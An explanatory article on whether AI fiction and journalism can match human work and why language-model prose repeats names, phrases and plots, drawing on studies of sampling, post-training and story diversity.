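# Can AI match human novels and investigative journalism, and why does model prose repeat itself?

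## What is being compared, and how does a language model write?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people often ask them for stories. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. They found some kind of fiction-writing in over a third, much of it from a small group of heavy users. Whether these programs can match a human novelist or a team of investigative reporters is a separate and harder question.

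As of December 2026, AI can often match human writing for a page or two. Readers who do not know who wrote a short passage frequently like the AI's version as much as the human one, or more. On present evidence, AI cannot match a whole human novel. The quality tends to falter over the length of a book, and anyone who reads many AI stories side by side starts to see the same names, phrases and plots. In investigative journalism, models can take over some of the reading, sorting and drafting, but people still do most of the work of obtaining the facts on which an investigation rests.

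### What a novel takes, and what an investigation takes

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules* define a novel as a work of at least 40,000 words and a short story as one of fewer than 7,500. Most published novels are much longer than 40,000 words. The collection of contemporary books that Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used for comparison in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* holds about 2,700 titles and 287 million words, or roughly 106,000 words a book. That average is a little rough as a measure of novel length, since Piper (2022), in *The CONLIT Dataset of Contemporary Literature*, counts 820 works of non-fiction among the titles.

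A chatbot's ordinary reply is far shorter than a novel, averaging 385 words in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied. Newer models write at greater length, but researchers still tend to generate long stories in pieces. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) describes prompting for one chapter at a time, with each chapter building on the model's earlier output. The resulting four-chapter stories averaged between 6,500 and 9,400 words, depending on the model, which is less than a quarter of SFWA's minimum length for a novel. The researchers dropped some other models because their stories broke off, repeated themselves or switched to another language.

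Most authors take six months to a year to write a book, according to a 2021 survey by Reedsy, a company that sells services to writers. In *How Long Does It Take To Write A Novel?*, published by Writer's Digest, one novelist logged 222 days of outlining, drafting and editing for about 70,000 words, or about 315 finished words a day. With research days in China and Italy included, the book took a full year. A model produces 315 words in seconds, so novelists plainly don't need those months for typing.

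Much of the time goes into making the parts depend on one another. The design of Fabula, an experimental writing tool from Google DeepMind, illustrates some of this work. Its plan for each scene records what happens, where and when, in what social situation, and what the audience learns and feels (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, *Fabula*, 2026). Each significant character in the scene needs an objective, something to lose and an obstacle. A surprise has to overturn what the reader believed and still make sense in retrospect. For a revelation on page 300 of a novel to work, the writer must have let the reader believe the wrong thing on page 40 without cheating.

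The economist James T. Hamilton described investigative reporting to the Columbia Journalism Review as original work, on a matter of substance, that someone wants to keep secret (*Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting*, 2017). This definition can be stretched slightly to include facts that nobody was hiding but nobody had pieced together. Hamilton had analysed 12,000 entries to an American investigative reporting prize from 1979 to 2010, and the average entry had taken six months.

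The length of an investigative story barely reflects the effort behind it. In *From the Pitch Stage to the Write Up*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the Senegalese editor Hamadou Tidiane Sy describes spending two and a half years co-producing an investigation. He submitted 4,500 words, which his editors cut to 2,000, and he now thinks they were right. In the same article, the South African editor Daneel Knoetze compares a good pitch to the opening of a criminal case, with a possible offence, a suspect, and evidence that the reporter already has or can realistically get. The process ends with a line-by-line check that every sentence is supported, because a wrong one may bring a lawsuit.

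Some investigations are very large. The Cancer Calculus, a 2026 project on the price of Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, took a year and involved 124 journalists in 37 countries, according to GIJN. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which led the project, lists 47 media partners, hundreds of interviews and 1,018 public records requests in 27 countries.

The two crafts therefore require very different things from a writing program. A novel's text is the product itself, whereas the text of an investigation is the last and smallest part of the work. A program that could write Sy's 2,000 words perfectly in ten seconds would have saved him very little of his two and a half years.

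### Four meanings of "match"

People who argue about whether AI can match human writers are often arguing about different things.

They may mean that a text can pass as human, so that readers or detection software fail to recognize it as a model's work. This is a low standard because much human writing is dull, and meeting it is only weak evidence of quality.

They may mean that readers like the text at least as much as human writing. The best evidence comes from blind comparisons, in which readers choose between passages without knowing who or what wrote them. Mirowski and colleagues cite one in which judges with graduate-level training in writing found that models further trained on particular authors' works succeeded at short prose in those authors' styles. Preferences depend on the reader, though. Some of the users Gupta and colleagues studied requested near-identical versions of one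 story for weeks or months. These users do not seem to mind formulaic writing and may even want it.

Matching human books can also mean selling as well as they do. Gupta and colleagues cite economic research that attributes a large influx of self-published digital books to language models. Many of these books have few ratings on Amazon, so people either aren't reading them or don't like them.

Or it can mean lasting value. For a novel, that is whether people still read it, argue about it and borrow from it decades later, which nobody can yet test for a book from 2025. Journalism's value is public and comes sooner, and Hamilton has tried to estimate it. He studied a 2008 series in North Carolina's *News and Observer*, which found that over about eight years, 580 people on probation had gone on to be convicted of killing someone. The series cost $216,500, and Hamilton estimated that each dollar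 spent brought the state $287 in net benefits in the first full year of the reforms that followed. Only 6 percent of the state's households paid for the printed paper, so it received little of that value as revenue. The standard should not be set too high, since barely more than 1 percent of the prize entries in Hamilton's data led to a new law.

In fiction, these meanings roughly align. But in investigative journalism, passing as human and pleasing readers count for very little by themselves, because an article that everybody enjoys is still a failure if it accuses the wrong person.

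### One token at a time

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace the idea behind language models to the mathematician Claude Shannon's work of 1948, before computers could make much use of it. They explain the idea with the opening of *Moby-Dick*. To judge how predictable "Call me Ishmael" is, one can count how often "me" follows "call" in a large body of text, compared with "you" or "the", and how often "Ishmael" follows "me". These counts give probabilities, and a table of them is a crude language model.

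A modern model replaces the table with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training. It can therefore handle sequences that never occur in its training text, and it can take into account far more than the last word or two. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. A novel of average length would take more than 100,000 of these steps.

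Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more predictable or more varied. Suppose the text so far is "She opened the", and the model gives "door" a chance of 0.5, "letter" 0.3 and "window" 0.2. (A real model would also give some probability to thousands of other tokens.) The program raises each chance to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 0.5, the power is 2. Squaring gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.38, and dividing by 0.38 gives about 0.66 for "door", 0.24 for "letter" and 0.11 for "window".

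| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| letter | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| window | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so researchers often use it to study a model's own tendencies. Near 0, the model picks "door" almost every time. As the temperature rises well above 1, the model picks unlikely words more and more often, and eventually the prose stops making sense.

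However, temperature never changes the ranking of the words, so "door" stays ahead of "letter" at every setting. If three words start with chances of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the most likely word still comes up about 83 percent of the time at temperature 2. This is part of the reason raising the temperature reduces sameness less than one might expect. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tried it on whole stories and found that it did little to make the plots more diverse.

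A program that picks one token at a time can still plan. It can write an outline first, which then becomes part of the text that influences every later token. Many current models also write long working notes, one token at a time, before they answer.

### From base model to assistant

A language model's probabilities come from its training. Most companies publish little about how they train their models, so the clearest example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence.

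A language model starts as a base model, which learns only to predict text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other material, then on 100 billion more weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on 50 or 100 billion (depending on the model's size) that included many long documents. It could then handle about 65,000 tokens at once, very roughly half an average novel. Other current models can handle far more. Training data has included fiction from early on. Roland and So note that the first GPT learned from seven thousand novels, and that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

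A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Thennal D K and Hatzel left the base version of the smaller Olmo 3 out of their story experiments because it did not write coherent stories and kept missing the word limit. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant, usually in three stages.

After a model has learned to predict web pages, developers first train it to imitate example answers. They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token, in the same way. This is called supervised fine-tuning.

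The next stage is preference tuning. Each training example pairs two answers to the same prompt, one that a human or AI judge chose and one that the judge rejected. Training makes the chosen kind of answer more probable and the rejected kind less so. The Olmo models use direct preference optimization, which trains directly on these pairs. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) briefly describes the method. An older approach first trains a separate model to predict the judges' choices, then uses its predictions to score answers.

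In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics or code, the scorer can be a simple program that checks the result. No program can check whether an ending is moving, so the score for fiction has to come from somebody's taste or from a model that approximates it.

The Allen Institute spent 56 days on its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, and post-training took only about nine of them. But every story an ordinary user gets from a chatbot comes from a model that has been post-trained.

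### Three kinds of repetition

"AI writing is repetitive" can refer to three separate faults, and a cure for one need not touch the others.

A loop is repetition within a passage, such as "The sea was calm and the sea was calm and the sea was calm." Language models are prone to loops because they predict each token from the text so far, so each repeated phrase makes another repeat more likely. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reproduces a bad case, a seaside fantasy that reads normally for 18 chapters and then turns into an endless, unpunctuated string of uplifting abstractions in chapter 19.

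Recurrence is repetition across a long text. In chapter 2, for example, a detective lets out a breath she did not know she was holding, and she does it again in chapters 5, 9 and 14. A reader who saw only one of these chapters would find the sentence passable.

Sameness means similarity between separate outputs. Two strangers might ask for a story on different days and both get a lighthouse keeper called Elias, a character Hamilton and Mimno found repeatedly in 20,000 AI stories. Researchers call this mode collapse, the tendency to return the same few outputs when many would be acceptable. The sameness also extends to models from different companies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that one stock Spanish phrase for turning a story in a new direction appeared in the output of all 20 models tested.

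AI fiction can do well in a blind comparison and still be monotonous in bulk, because someone who reads a single story cannot see how similar it is to the others. Thennal D K and Hatzel measured this similarity by having software compare a reference story with two others written to the same prompt and pick the one with the closer plot. When a person wrote the reference, the software picked a second person's story over a model's only 30.8 percent of the time. When one of the larger models wrote it, the software picked that model's second attempt over a rival's story 80 to 90 percent of the time in nearly every case.

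## What do models repeat, and how is it measured?

Two AI stories may share a phrase, a sentence structure, or a whole plot with the same lesson at the end. Phrases are the easiest to count, but they change quickly. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produces far fewer em-dashes than its predecessors. Plot probably changes more slowly, but measuring it requires reading thousands of stories and recording what happens in each. Another language model now usually does this.

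### Words, phrases and sentences

Repetition can be measured without literary judgement by counting phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) counted the four-word sequences in about eight million words each of human and model text from a public collection. The number of different sequences was 89 percent of the total in the human text and 69 percent in the model text, where 100 percent would mean that no sequence was repeated. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text. The models also used fewer different words, about 46,000 against 123,000.

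Misspellings inflate such counts for human text, but the gap in phrases remained when Massaro left out every sequence that occurred only once. A bigger worry is that Massaro did not match the two samples by subject, and models that answer many similar prompts will repeat phrases for that reason alone. Massaro also argues that fewer sequences mean fewer ideas, which assumes that different wordings are different claims. Massaro admits this assumption is coarse, and any paraphrase disproves it.

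The same study compares a memoir "by ChatGPT" with the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams*, at about 31,000 words each. In the Adams text, 99 percent of four-word sequences are distinct, compared with 76 percent in the memoir, which uses the phrase "as an AI" 110 times. The memoir dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence about current models.

Repetition in newer models' prose is subtler. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) compares 1,400 opening chapters that GPT-5 wrote for would-be prize novels with 258 human novels that had won or been shortlisted for major prizes. The word that most distinguished the AI chapters was "not". That fits the common complaint about "not X but Y", though a count of single words can't show which construction is responsible. "Because", "if" and "we" were also more common in the AI chapters, as were "wrote",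 "sentence" and "paper", which suggests that GPT-5 tends to write about writing. "Him", "her", "was", "just" and "ain't" were more common in the human novels. Wilkens considers these differences modest, since they mostly concern pronouns and function words.

None of these counts shows whether models took a phrase from existing prose. Researchers can check with infini-gram, a search engine that counts how often a phrase of any length occurs in very large collections of text. It comes from Ai2, the institute that makes the Olmo models.

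*Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* covers eight kinds of text and eleven models, and reports that the human writing tended to have simpler syntax and more varied meaning. In *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, Rallapalli et al. (2026) conclude that the choice of model and the genre generally affect style more than prompting or settings such as temperature, so users have limited control over a given model's style.

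### Recognizing AI stories without their wording

Russell and colleagues tested whether AI fiction is still recognizable when its style is ignored. They took 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a collection of pirated books, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a prompt of up to 120 words that could have led to each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 were then each given every prompt, and they refused 24 times in total. Counting the originals, this produced 61,608 stories, or six for nearly every prompt, with an average length of 4,753 words.

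To decide what to look for, the researchers had GPT-5.1 turn 600 of the stories into outlines of their characters, motives, causes, flashbacks and revelations. GPT-5.1 then compared the outlines that came from the same prompt and proposed questions whose answers might distinguish the writers, such as whether the narrator comments on the story's themes, or how often the story jumps in time on a scale from 1 to 5. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions, or features, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story.

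For the main test, they removed 47 features that depended on style, which left 257 narrative features. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to label stories as human or AI from these features alone. They then tested it on 8,262 stories whose prompts were not used in training.

The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2 percent. This measure is useful here because the collection holds five AI stories for every human one, so a program that always answered "AI" would be right 83 percent of the time. F1 combines two quantities. For human stories, precision is the share of stories labelled human that really are human, and recall is the share of human stories that the program finds. The formula is

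F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when both quantities are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for human stories and the F1 for AI stories. The program that always answers "AI" scores 0 on the first and about 0.91 on the second, for a macro-F1 of about 45 percent. The StoryScope classifier scored 0.89 on human stories and about 0.98 on AI ones.

Adding the style features back raised the macro-F1 to 96.0 percent, and a selection of just 30 features reached 84.8 percent. Programs trained on the raw text scored up to 99.9 percent, so wording remains the easiest way to recognize these models' fiction. The new finding is that the classifier scores only slightly lower without it.

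Two checks support the result. Three of the models wrote much shorter stories than the human authors, but the score stayed at 93.2 percent on a subset of stories matched for length. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, redundant explanation and purple prose, the score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 percent.

### Stated morals and tidy plots

The table gives some of the features that most reliably separate the two groups. The AI figures are averages over the five models.

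| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion shown mainly through the body and metaphor | 38% | 81% |
| Emotion mainly named outright | 29% | 8% |
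| Named references to other works | 47% | 24% |
| Explicitness of themes or morals (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| Jumps in time (1 to 5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |

A typical AI story, then, follows one line of events in order, has the main character resolve the conflict, and explains what it meant. The figures are most lopsided for emotion. Writing teachers often tell students to show a feeling instead of naming it, and the models do this constantly, describing tight chests and cold sweat instead of writing "she was afraid".

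But most of these differences are matters of degree. More than half of the human stories also have a narrator who comments on the theme, and more than half have no subplots. The difference in time jumps is about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. No single feature would reliably identify an AI story, and the classifier succeeds by combining many small differences.

The prompts may have produced some of the moralizing. Gemini's instructions were to convey each story's "essence / theme / style", and the sample prompt in the paper asks for a forensic case that "challenges her academic detachment". The human author had no such prompt. A model given the theme in its prompt may well state it in the story, but Russell and colleagues did not test how much this matters.

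They also measured how unusual each story was by treating its features as coordinates and averaging the distance to its 25 nearest neighbours. They ranked the stories by this distance, from 0 (most ordinary) to 1 (rarest). Human stories averaged 0.71 and AI stories 0.49. The human story was the rarest of the six for its prompt 58 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent expected by chance.

The gap is real but probably somewhat inflated. Five-sixths of the stories in the pool came from models, so an AI story could have many more neighbours of its own kind. The average distance from a group's own centre, which depends less on this mixture, was about a fifth larger for human stories than for the average model. The two groups also overlap a great deal. The rarest 1 percent of the test stories consisted of 42 human and 41 AI stories. Since the test set held five times as many AI stories,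 a human story was about five times as likely to be in that group, but models do sometimes produce structurally odd stories.

### Can a model be trusted to read the stories?

Language models proposed the StoryScope questions and answered them. Gemini gave much the same answers when it repeated the task, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Russell and colleagues therefore had two people answer 240 questions about 12 stories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.84 between the people and Gemini, and was 0.74 between the two people. This agreement is good, but the sample of stories is very small.

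A larger check was less reassuring. In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Payam (2026) relabelled 14 of the features in 400 of the AI stories without knowing which model wrote each one. He could compare individual labels for 200 of the stories. His labels matched StoryScope's 86 percent of the time on whether the narration was in the first or third person, but only 29 percent of the time on whether the protagonist mostly acts or reacts, and 35 percent on how fully the ending resolves things. Requiring an exact match is a strict test for graded scales. Payam also worked alone, from labels that an AI had drafted, so his labels are not necessarily more accurate than StoryScope's.

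How similar the models' stories appear depends a good deal on the choice of labels. Payam measured how much more alike two models' stories are when they answer the same prompt than when they answer two similar prompts. In a sample of 40 prompts, the same-prompt stories were 38 percent closer on average when compared using StoryScope's labels, and 19 percent closer using his own. This suggests that the models still converge, but perhaps half as strongly. Human writers might also converge if they shared a prompt, but the collection includes no human stories written to these prompts.

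### The same plot again

Xu and colleagues (2025) measured repeated plots more directly in *Echoes in AI*, scoring how often plot elements came back when a model continued the same story several times. According to Wilkens's summary, the elements recur across AI stories, while people's plots are rarely recreated. Thennal D K and Hatzel object that this method works on 30-word segments and never compares whole narratives.

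The three-story comparisons mentioned earlier used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words. The two stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so copying was unlikely. Ten models then wrote two stories per prompt. When the reference story was written by a model, the software found a human story closer to it than another AI story in only 9 to 17 percent of cases.

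GPT-5 did much of the plot comparison, so people in India and Nigeria judged 100 of the comparisons as a check. Pairs of human judges agreed on 86 percent of them, and the three automatic methods agreed with the judges on 77 to 82 percent. The judges saw the same pattern as the automatic methods. When given one model's story, they said 91 percent of the time that another model's story was closer to it than a human story was. They also tended to find a human story closer to a model's than to another person's, but this is based on only 11 comparisons.

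Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that large models converge on a sort of average story, which would explain why two human stories can each resemble an AI story more than they resemble each other. If stories are points scattered independently around a centre, the squared distance from a story to the centre is, on average, half the squared distance between two stories.

Asking models for something different barely helped. In one experiment, models took turns writing stories, and each was given all the earlier ones and told to make its own as different as possible. Each model's stories became less like its own earlier ones, but the AI stories remained much closer to one another than to human ones. In another experiment, the researchers varied the temperature of the smaller Olmo 3 models from 0.2 to 1.0. This had much effect only on the version that had been trained on example answers but had not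 yet gone through preference tuning. Both experiments relied on the least accurate of the researchers' three automatic methods, so they may have missed small improvements.

In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, a study of Chinese web fiction, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the model Doubao wrote nearly the same plot five times. They adapted the work of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who described fairy tales as sequences of standard plot functions, such as a prohibition, a departure or a rescue. Their 34 functions include the "golden finger", a special power or advantage that the hero acquires. They gave three models an opening in which the hero loses his memory, and each model continued it five times. In all five of Doubao's continuations, the scene is set, a misfortune comes to light, the hero learns something, a benefactor or golden finger appears, the hero reacts, and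 he gains an ability. The continuations differ only in the middle, where two have memory loss and three have a fight.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models repeat plots because they don't understand narrative functions, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. Doubao was among the best of the models tested at identifying the functions in a passage, yet it wrote the most uniform continuations. The experiment was also very small, used older models, and had no human continuations for comparison.

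### Sameness between models, and a counterexample

The best-known claim that different companies' models give the same answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times each. They described two clusters of answers, one calling time a river and the other calling it a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence using answers from 43 models, which the original team had shared with them. Of these answers, 90 percent used the river, 3 percent used weaving, and the rest were scattered over many rare comparisons. This is, if anything, more concentrated than two clusters, but it also shows that there are alternatives a better prompt could bring out.

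They also object to how Jiang's team measured similarity. The team used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scored the similarity of pairs. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. More than 60 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8, whereas answers to different prompts typically score about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when they express quite different ideas, because they share a subject and a format. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also score above 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

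Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a crowd of human writers might do it nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but they suspected that most of the supposedly human crowdsourced answers came from language models.

Wilkens did compare models with human novelists. Contrary to most of this literature, he found that GPT-5's chapters scored as more varied than human prize novels when the prompt was detailed. He used the same kind of similarity score, where lower means more varied. The human novels averaged 0.635. GPT-5's chapters averaged 0.682 when the prompt asked only for the first chapter of a literary novel, but 0.580 when it included detailed instructions and the biography of an invented author, modelled on a real one.

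This comparison may favor the model, because each human score is averaged over a whole book, which tends to smooth away peculiarities, while each AI score describes one chapter. The evidence for the prompts' effect is stronger, since both sets of AI texts were chapters. Much of the variety evidently came from the 233 biographies, because chapters that shared one averaged 0.71. GPT-5 could write very different chapters when given different biographies, but that is a much bigger intervention than telling it to be different.

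### Does recognizable mean bad?

The StoryScope results can't support the headline 404 Media gave them, *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. Russell and colleagues never asked anyone to rate a story, and their classifier uses the same differences to identify both human and AI fiction.

From the raw text, a program could identify with a macro-F1 of 99.8 percent which of the six sources had written a story. Claude's stories are therefore almost perfectly distinguishable from GPT's, but this doesn't show that either set is worse. Even repetition is not always a fault. Samuel Beckett's *Lessness* is deliberately repetitive, and Massaro found that only 42 percent of its four-word sequences are distinct. By this measure, it is far more repetitive than the ChatGPT memoir.

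Some of the features in the table may well be weaknesses. Many readers dislike a narrator who explains the moral, and a plot without loose ends can feel lifeless. But fables state their morals, and plenty of good short stories have one plot in chronological order. To show that a feature makes stories worse, researchers would have to ask readers. Russell and colleagues also cite a study in which fine-tuning models to imitate human style cut the detection rate for creative writing from 97 to 3 percent, but the detection rate doesn't measure whether people enjoyed the writing.

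(According to 404 Media, Jenna Russell, the lead author of StoryScope, is also an intern at Pangram, an AI-detection company. This doesn't undermine the measurements, but it may help to explain why detection is the focus.)

### One good story and a thousand alike

Variety is a property of a collection of texts, so measuring it doesn't show whether any one of them is good. A thousand pages of random letters would have far more variety than a thousand copies of an excellent short story.

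According to Payam's summary of *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories as a group less diverse. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and none of them could see the loss of diversity by looking at their own story.

StoryScope compares one model with thousands of human authors, which is a little unfair. A prolific novelist has favourite plots too, and a model might look much less repetitive next to one such novelist, but none of these studies makes that comparison. StoryScope's comparison is still the relevant one for the variety of fiction as a whole, because a single model can supply stories to a very large number of people who would otherwise have read or written different ones.

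Repetition also makes writing seem worse over time. A twist surprises only readers who haven't seen it before, and a striking image loses its effect when it is repeated. The first story about a lonely lighthouse keeper may deserve its good reviews, but an editor who has read forty of them will judge the next one more harshly, even if it is just as well written.

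## Why do models converge on the same tropes?

The names and settings that are most common in AI fiction are rare in novels and on the web. This contradicts the common explanation that language models repeat whatever people write most often because they learn from human writing.

Hamilton and Mimno collected their 20,000 stories from small versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Olmo 3. They sent each model five variations of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. They then used another model to list the names, settings and professions in every story, and separated the most common words from the rest with a statistical test for sudden drops in frequency. This left 11 words: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one location (lighthouse).

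At least one of the 11 words appears in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2 percent, and 56 percent of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The table shows how often some of these words appear per million words of text.

| Word | AI stories | Contemporary books | Fiction in Olmo 3's web data | Stories in Olmo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
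| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The name "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the AI stories as in published books. Amateur writers don't use words common in the AI stories much either. Only 235 of 272,600 human stories from a Reddit writing forum mention a lighthouse.

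The models share this small stock of words but differ in which ones they use most. Gemini used "Elias" about 10,750 times per million words and almost never used "Mara", while GPT-5.4 Mini used "Mara" about as often as Gemini used "Elias". Olmo used "Elara" more than either of those names. Claude rarely used any of the three, but it used "lighthouse" more than twice as often as any other model.

### Tracing Elias through the training data

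Of the four models, only Olmo 3 has public training data. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in its post-training data, of which only 3,053 (3.8 percent) contain any of the 11 words. This overcounts lighthouse stories, since it includes any story that mentions a mayor.

The table compares four models' stories with one model's training data, which is slightly unfair. But the gap remains when Olmo's stories are compared with its own data. "Elias" appears about 17 times as often in Olmo's stories as in its post-training stories, "Elara" about 61 times as often, and "lighthouse" about 194 times as often.

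The words are more common in the data for later stages of post-training. They appear in 3.0 percent of stories in the example answers, 8.0 percent in the preference data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. This points towards preference tuning as a cause, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answer in each preference pair. Preference tuning trains the model on the difference between the two answers, so if the rejected stories mention Elias just as often, these pairs would not teach the model to favour the name.

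The prompt also matters, because a model learns which text tends to follow a particular request. Many of Olmo's training stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games or cartoons. "Write a story" mentions none of these, so the relevant examples may be a much smaller set of generic stories, where lighthouse stories are more concentrated. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) calls this kind of mismatch between the situations in the training data and those in which people use a model "context shift". It could account for some of the gap. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts, though their counts come from the simple ones.

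They don't explain why such a small share of the stories has so much influence. They suggest that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, but leave this for future work. They also took stories only from the finished Olmo model, so their results can't show at which stage of training Elias becomes dominant.

### Which stage of training removes the variety?

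*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model: the base model, and the same model after training on example answers, after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning. The researchers took 3,023 human-written stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from a writing workshop and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut the stories off at 40, 60, 80 or 90 percent of their length and had each version write five continuations, which they could compare with what the human author had written.

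One of their measures is how unevenly a story moves between subjects. Software turns each sentence into an embedding and calculates the distance from each one to the next. The score is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their average. A passage that stays on one subject and then jumps to another scores high, while a passage that moves by the same amount each time scores 0. For example, steps of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 score about 0.16, while four steps of 1.1, which cover the same total distance, score 0.

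The results below are for the *New Yorker* stories.

| | Human | Base model | After example answers | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of steps between subjects | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The unevenness is 8 percent below the human level in the base model, 15 percent below after training on example answers, and 22 percent below after preference tuning. So over a third of the final shortfall existed before post-training. Reinforcement learning barely changed either measure.

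The base model's style varies six times as much as the human authors' does, which is a sign of instability rather than talent. With further training, the model's five continuations of the same opening became more alike, and after preference tuning their style varied only about 40 percent as much as the base model's. The fact that one model should vary less than hundreds of authors can't explain this drop, because the comparison is between versions of the same model. The drop after training on example answers is harder to interpret, because the base model received only the story's opening, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it.

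Post-training also made the stories calmer, apparently turning melodrama into blandness. A classifier labelled about 20 percent of the human sentences as conflict, compared with 47 percent of the base model's and 7.5 percent of the finished model's. It labelled 29 percent of the human sentences as neutral, compared with 13 percent of the base model's and 45 percent of the finished model's. The finished model is therefore closer than the base model to the human figure on conflict and about equally far from it on neutral sentences, so these results don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the finished model is further from human writing.

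The *New Yorker* stories lose most in emotion and style when the finished model continues them, because they start furthest from the way it writes. About 41 percent of their sentences express conflict, surprise or curiosity, compared with 26 percent in the workshop stories and 23 percent on StoryStar. In the model's continuations, the share is roughly 20 percent for all three collections, a fall of 21 points for the magazine and 6 or 7 for the others. The continuations are also almost identical in style across the collections. StoryStar fiction loses less because it was already closer to the model's default, which doesn't mean the model writes it well. StoryStar's human stories score highest on steps between subjects, at 0.110, so the magazine probably doesn't lose the most on that measure.

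Li and colleagues also compared the base and finished versions of models from three other companies, and the finished versions were again calmer and more even. They didn't ask readers whether the continuations felt flat.

Training on example answers can reduce a model's variety more than preference tuning does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two branches of the smaller Olmo 3 model across 15 tasks, including story writing. One branch trained on about 2.3 million example answers written by just two other models. It lost 62 percent of the base model's variety of meaning at that stage and another 4 points in preference tuning. The other branch trained on answers from a broader set of sources. It lost 38 percent at that stage and another 23 points in preference tuning. Both ended with 34 to 38 percent of the base model's variety.

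For stories, the loss of variety came with a large gain in quality. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers estimated that the 16 stories amounted to 6.9 distinct ones for the base model and about 2.6 for each finished model. But an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. In one of these branches, the wording became more varied even though the meaning became less so, which means the model repeated much the same story in different words.

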